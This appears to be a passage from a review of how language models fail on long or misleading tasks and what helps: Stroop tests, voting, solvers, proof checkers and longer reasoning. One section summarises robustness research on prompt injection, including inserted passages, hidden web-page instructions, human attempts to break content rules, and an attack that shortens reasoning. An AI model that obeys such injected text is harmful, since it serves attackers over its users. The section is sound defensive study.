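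*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026) tested language models on the task. The main tests gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, images containing 1 to 40 words.

According to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, puts the 40-word scores lower, at 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. The two accounts may refer to different conditions.

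The models failed when the list was long and the words named different colours from the ones they were printed in. Length alone wasn't enough to cause the failures. The models named the colours of rows of X's almost perfectly, and the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that their performance remained excellent when word and colour matched. Accuracy also fell further than it would have if errors had compounded at a constant rate. Even if a list counted as correct only when every colour was right, 91% over 5 words would imply 83% over 10 and 47% over 40.

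Accuracy on mismatched words was close to zero when the list also contained matching ones, possibly because naming the colour and reading the word give the same answer for a matching word. The model's earlier answers then give it less evidence that the task is to name colours. Self-conditioning could worsen the problem, since each word the model reads by mistake makes reading look more like the task.

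Patel and colleagues argue instead that transformers lack executive control, the human ability to hold on to a goal and suppress an automatic response, and that this is a fundamental limit of the architecture. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task but still got only seven of the ten colours right.

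The results don't establish a limit of the architecture. Some of the bias may come from how models process images. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on more than 23,000 Stroop images. CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink colour 15.9%, with ten colours to choose from. Image processing can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o named most colours correctly on short lists.

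Model size also makes a difference. *CogBattery* (2026) used a text-only version of the task. Models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models gave the word itself as the answer to 37.6% of mismatched items, about 33 percentage points more often than people did. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, this gap was only about 9 points, which suggests that the problem is not a fixed property of transformers. The test did not vary the length of the list.

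The PNAS Nexus study found similar failures in the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Patel told Dolan that the team does not claim language models are unable to do the task. More training data would probably let them handle longer lists, Patel said, but the improvement would likely be specific to the task and not a general form of control. Some models occasionally wrote and ran a program to identify the colours, and tended to get them all right when they did. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision to keep from reading the words.

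## What lowers the error rate: checking, voting, tools and longer reasoning

Developers can lower the error rate by splitting a task into small steps, voting on each step, handing work to a tool, having the model check itself or letting it reason for longer. A psychologist who wants to know what a network can do alone would say that a model that writes a program is avoiding the test, but someone who only needs the right answer will welcome the program and any other help. All these methods take extra computing, which can be a better use of resources than a bigger model. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), small models that use such methods can sometimes outperform much larger ones.

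### Splitting a task and voting on each step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

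For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by k votes. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and the model otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Every sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins has a mirror image, with the right and wrong votes exchanged. The winning sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. These are also the odds that the correct answer wins, which gives

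P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing s steps without an error is this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the result for the 20-disk puzzle when p is 0.99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of solving the puzzle | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
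| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead, k, from three votes to four takes a third more computation and raises the success rate from 34% to 99%. Each extra vote makes a wrong step 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to keep the same success rate. GPT-4.1 mini made about one error per 1,000 steps. At that rate, a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, gives a success rate of about 99.9%.

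Voting works best on very short pieces of work, because the answers have to match. If each call covered 1,000 moves at 99% step accuracy, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the cost would rise by about the same factor. Splitting the work into short pieces also keeps earlier answers out of the prompt. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same however many disks the puzzle had, but in many experiments in earlier sections it rose with length.

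### When the votes share a mistake

The formula assumes that the votes are independent and that the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step failed both times. But in the full run, some steps were much harder than others. When the researchers included very long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than the one or two times expected by chance.

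Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to roughly 10%, apparently because long answers came from attempts that had already gone wrong. The system therefore discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, along with badly formatted ones. One step still took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk, when the top disk was disk 2, and put disk 13 on that peg.

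Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If p, the probability that a single vote is right, is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four gives it 16% of the time. With a lead of three, one such step among a million would limit the success rate of the whole task to 23%.

*LEAD* found such steps in Checker Jumping, again with the optimal strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few once there were 12 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2's error rate also rose above 50% on a few steps once there were 15 of each colour. The models mostly chose the right move but miscounted long rows of identical checkers when they wrote out the new position. O4-mini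 tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

When every step is a separate model call, the call after an error starts from the wrong position and has nothing to compare it with. LEAD, a remedy for this "no-recovery bottleneck", first collects several answers for one step and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed step.

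This works because a step can be easier for a model when it reaches that step partway through a sequence than when it starts there. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76% of runs, whereas single-step calls failed beyond 11 checkers. When the researchers left out the sequences that began at the earlier position, the success rate with 13 checkers fell to zero.

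LEAD used about 7 million tokens for the 195 moves of the 13-checker puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. LEAD also fails if the first answers all agree on the same mistake. If a step has an error rate of 95% and the model always makes the same error, 17 answers will all agree on it 42% of the time. The researchers ran into this problem on the 17-checker puzzle and used 70 answers. In the example above, that would reduce the risk to 3%.

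The researchers suggest two changes that they did not test. Votes from several models might be more independent than repeated votes from one, because the hard steps differed between models. Numbering the checkers might also help, since the numbered disks in the Tower of Hanoi cause fewer such errors.

Both systems also require a known way to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which models proposed the divisions themselves and voted on them. It correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. Multiplication divides naturally into smaller multiplications, but in research mathematics finding the right intermediate results can be most of the work.

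### Tools that do the calculation

A developer can have a program carry out a model's steps instead of making the model more reliable at them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this on puzzles in which a model must put a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The depth d of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Planning is easy, because repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always solves the puzzle, but the model has to keep track of the row as it changes.

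The table gives accuracy for four of the 12 models on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps. The last column shows accuracy when the model could call an exact solver.

| Model | Unaided | Told the number of swaps | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 21% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 34% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 46% | 93% |

Across all 12 models, accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% unaided and from 76% to 94% with the solver. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

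Guo and colleagues describe the unaided results with an error rate that rises steadily along the chain:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, and γ/L is the amount it rises with each step. (The data determine only the ratio of γ to L.) Adding up these rates gives an upper limit on the chance of completing d steps without an error:

P(no errors) ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γd(d + 1)/(2L))

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, so the error rate is about 2% at the start and 5% by step 30. The limit on accuracy falls to 95% at 2.4 steps and to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would reach one half at about 35 steps. The logarithm of accuracy has a linear and a quadratic term, as in Hou and colleagues' magnet model.

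Guo and colleagues call the 50% point the deterministic horizon, which was between 19 and 31 steps for the models they tested. They argue that it reflects a limit of the architecture, because attention spreads over more tokens as the chain grows. The evidence for this is thin, because the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate, and they did not measure the other factor their explanation depends on. They also found that training on correct solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples. The horizon also depends on the task, since some reasoning models lasted far longer on the running sum.

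The benefit of tools is also smaller than it appears in the table. The solver finds the whole sequence of swaps, so the model only has to copy the puzzle in and the answer out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their result is therefore an upper limit. Even so, formatting and copying errors caused 6% to 24% of attempts to fail. The tax-return experiment was a harder test because the models had to write the program themselves, but accuracy still improved.

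### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean examines a proof that someone else has produced and accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. An accepted proof of a million steps is therefore as trustworthy as one of ten, apart from the small risk of a fault in the checker.

Checking each intermediate result separately makes a long derivation more likely to succeed. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one. It would prove all 20 in one pass about once in a million tries. If a checker tests each result and the model repeats only the failures, it needs about 40 attempts at individual results on average. With a checker, the correct answer only has to appear once, whereas voting requires it to be the most common answer. A model that proves a result in 2% of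 independent attempts has a 98% chance of proving it within 200.

The checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, so a reader must check this carefully. A statement that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, as in "let x be a real number with x² = −1", any conclusion follows and the checker will accept the proof. The reader must also confirm that the author has not added axioms to make the proof easier.

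A failed proof attempt reveals little, since the statement may be false or the model may not have found a proof. Many technical questions have no formal version. A checker can confirm a drug dose calculation but not the measurement that went into it.

### Models that check their own work

Without an outside check, a model has to find its own mistakes. In 2023 Jie Huang and co-authors reported that language models of the time could not reliably do this. When the researchers asked models to review their answers to reasoning questions without telling them whether the answers were right, accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell. Some earlier successes with self-correction had depended on using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

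False alarms can make a review harmful. If a model gets 90% of questions right, and a review fixes 20% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, accuracy falls to 87.5%. At 90% accuracy, a review helps only if the percentage of wrong answers it fixes is more than nine times the percentage of right answers it spoils.

Reasoning models changed this because their training reinforces the habit of rechecking steps if that habit corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

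Rechecking still fails when the model repeats its first mistake. Meyerson and colleagues print a Tower of Hanoi answer in which GPT-4.1 mini proposed moving disk 2 although disk 1 lay on top of it. The model detected that it had found three legal moves where there should have been only one. It listed the top disks again, correctly, but then proposed the same illegal move and reached the 2,048-token limit while still writing out the result. GPT-4.1 mini is not a reasoning model, but reasoning models also check their work with the same network that wrote it. By contrast, a program's output or a proof checker's error message gives the network new information.

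### Longer reasoning against inserted text

More reasoning can also help a model ignore text inserted to mislead it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on simple arithmetic and on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. An attacker could write anything there and tried to make the model answer with one more than the correct answer, seven times the correct answer, or 42.

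In one kind of attack, the passage contained many solved examples with the kind of wrong answer the attacker wanted. In another, a second language model rewrote the passage up to 25 times, using the results of its failed attempts. Longer passages and more rewrites made the attacks more successful. But at any given attack strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

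Attack success didn't always fall steadily as reasoning increased. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because a model with very little reasoning could not follow the attacker's pattern, which requires solving the problem and then multiplying the answer by seven.

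The same trend appeared when the researchers hid instructions in web pages that a model had to read to answer a question. In a separate test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 23 at the highest. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it gave little protection in automated versions of this test, because the attacking model could reword a request until it was unclear whether an answer would break any rule.

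An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made models reason less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. An operator could detect this attack by watching for unusually short chains of thought.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models, with chains of thought set to lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model began to stop early, their software added the word "Wait" so that it continued, and if the model reached the limit, the software made it answer. QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions inserted into its data at the longest setting, up from 35% at the shortest. A limit of 100 tokens cuts off most reasoning almost at once, so part of this gain may come from removing that restriction. The prompts also told the models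 to ignore such instructions, and the researchers believe that longer reasoning helped mainly by giving the models time to apply this rule.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the chain of thought. They then counted any unwanted content in the reasoning as a failure, whatever the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the success rate against inserted instructions fell from about 90% at the shortest reasoning setting to below 20% at the longest.

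Counting failures this way makes some increase unavoidable, because every additional token is another chance to write something unwanted. A chance of one in 10,000 per token adds up to 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The harm depends on what the attacker wants. Writing a secret from the prompt in visible reasoning reveals it, but an attacker who wants a wrong answer gains nothing from a stray sentence in the reasoning if the answer is still right. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk when a model uses tools while it reasons, because it could act on an inserted instruction before it answers.

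*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning increased resistance to attacks most in models that were already fairly robust. A developer could therefore get more from longer reasoning by first training the model on examples of attacks.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, longer reasoning gives irrelevant text more influence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange. Between the description and the question, they inserted one to five distracting statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code.

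The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled test, models were asked to do a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural test, each model answered every question five times, and its shorter answers were compared with its longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer about questions with probability statements. On questions with code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled test. With five probability statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy improved with longer reasoning in the controlled test with code.

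The natural test can't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model that gets confused early may write more as a result. DeepSeek-R1's large drop appeared only in that test. Claude's accuracy also fell in the controlled test, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning did harm. In their chains of thought, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distracting details and tried to use everything in the prompt, which may explain the harm.

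Gema and colleagues had to design tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. It did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems. Si and colleagues' attack lengthened chains of thought with little or no loss of accuracy. The harm seems to be greatest when a trivial question is surrounded by text that looks like a difficult problem. When Gema and colleagues made the questions resemble famous paradoxes, o3 did better in the controlled test with more distracting statements, possibly because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

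### Remedies for long tasks and for misleading text

Most of these methods help more with long derivations than with misleading questions. Voting removes random mistakes, which are the ones that accumulate over many steps, but a misleading question affects every vote. Voting can therefore raise average accuracy while lowering worst-case accuracy. Suppose a model answers a normal version of a question correctly 90% of the time and an adversarial version 30% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. If the model is sampled until one answer leads by three votes, accuracy rises to 99.9% on the normal version and falls to 7% on the adversarial one.

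Tools have a similar weakness. If a question mentions the irrelevant detail that two notebooks have blue covers, and the model wrongly subtracts those notebooks, a program will still do the subtraction correctly. A proof checker will likewise accept a correct proof of a problem the model misread.

Longer reasoning helps on long tasks, where the model can write out and check intermediate results, and with misleading text, where it can compare what it has read with its instructions. It works best when the prompt makes clear which text to trust. Keeping prompts short also helps in both cases because there is less irrelevant text to cause errors, but whoever writes the prompt has to decide what to leave out without knowing which parts will matter.

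Voting could protect against misleading wordings if each vote used a different wording of the question. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts to make errors more independent, though they did not need this for the Tower of Hanoi. If only one wording in a thousand misleads the model, a random rewording will nearly always avoid it. However, earlier research cited by Zaremba and colleagues found that rewording can lower accuracy on ordinary questions, and that an attacker can search for text that still works after the model has reworded it.
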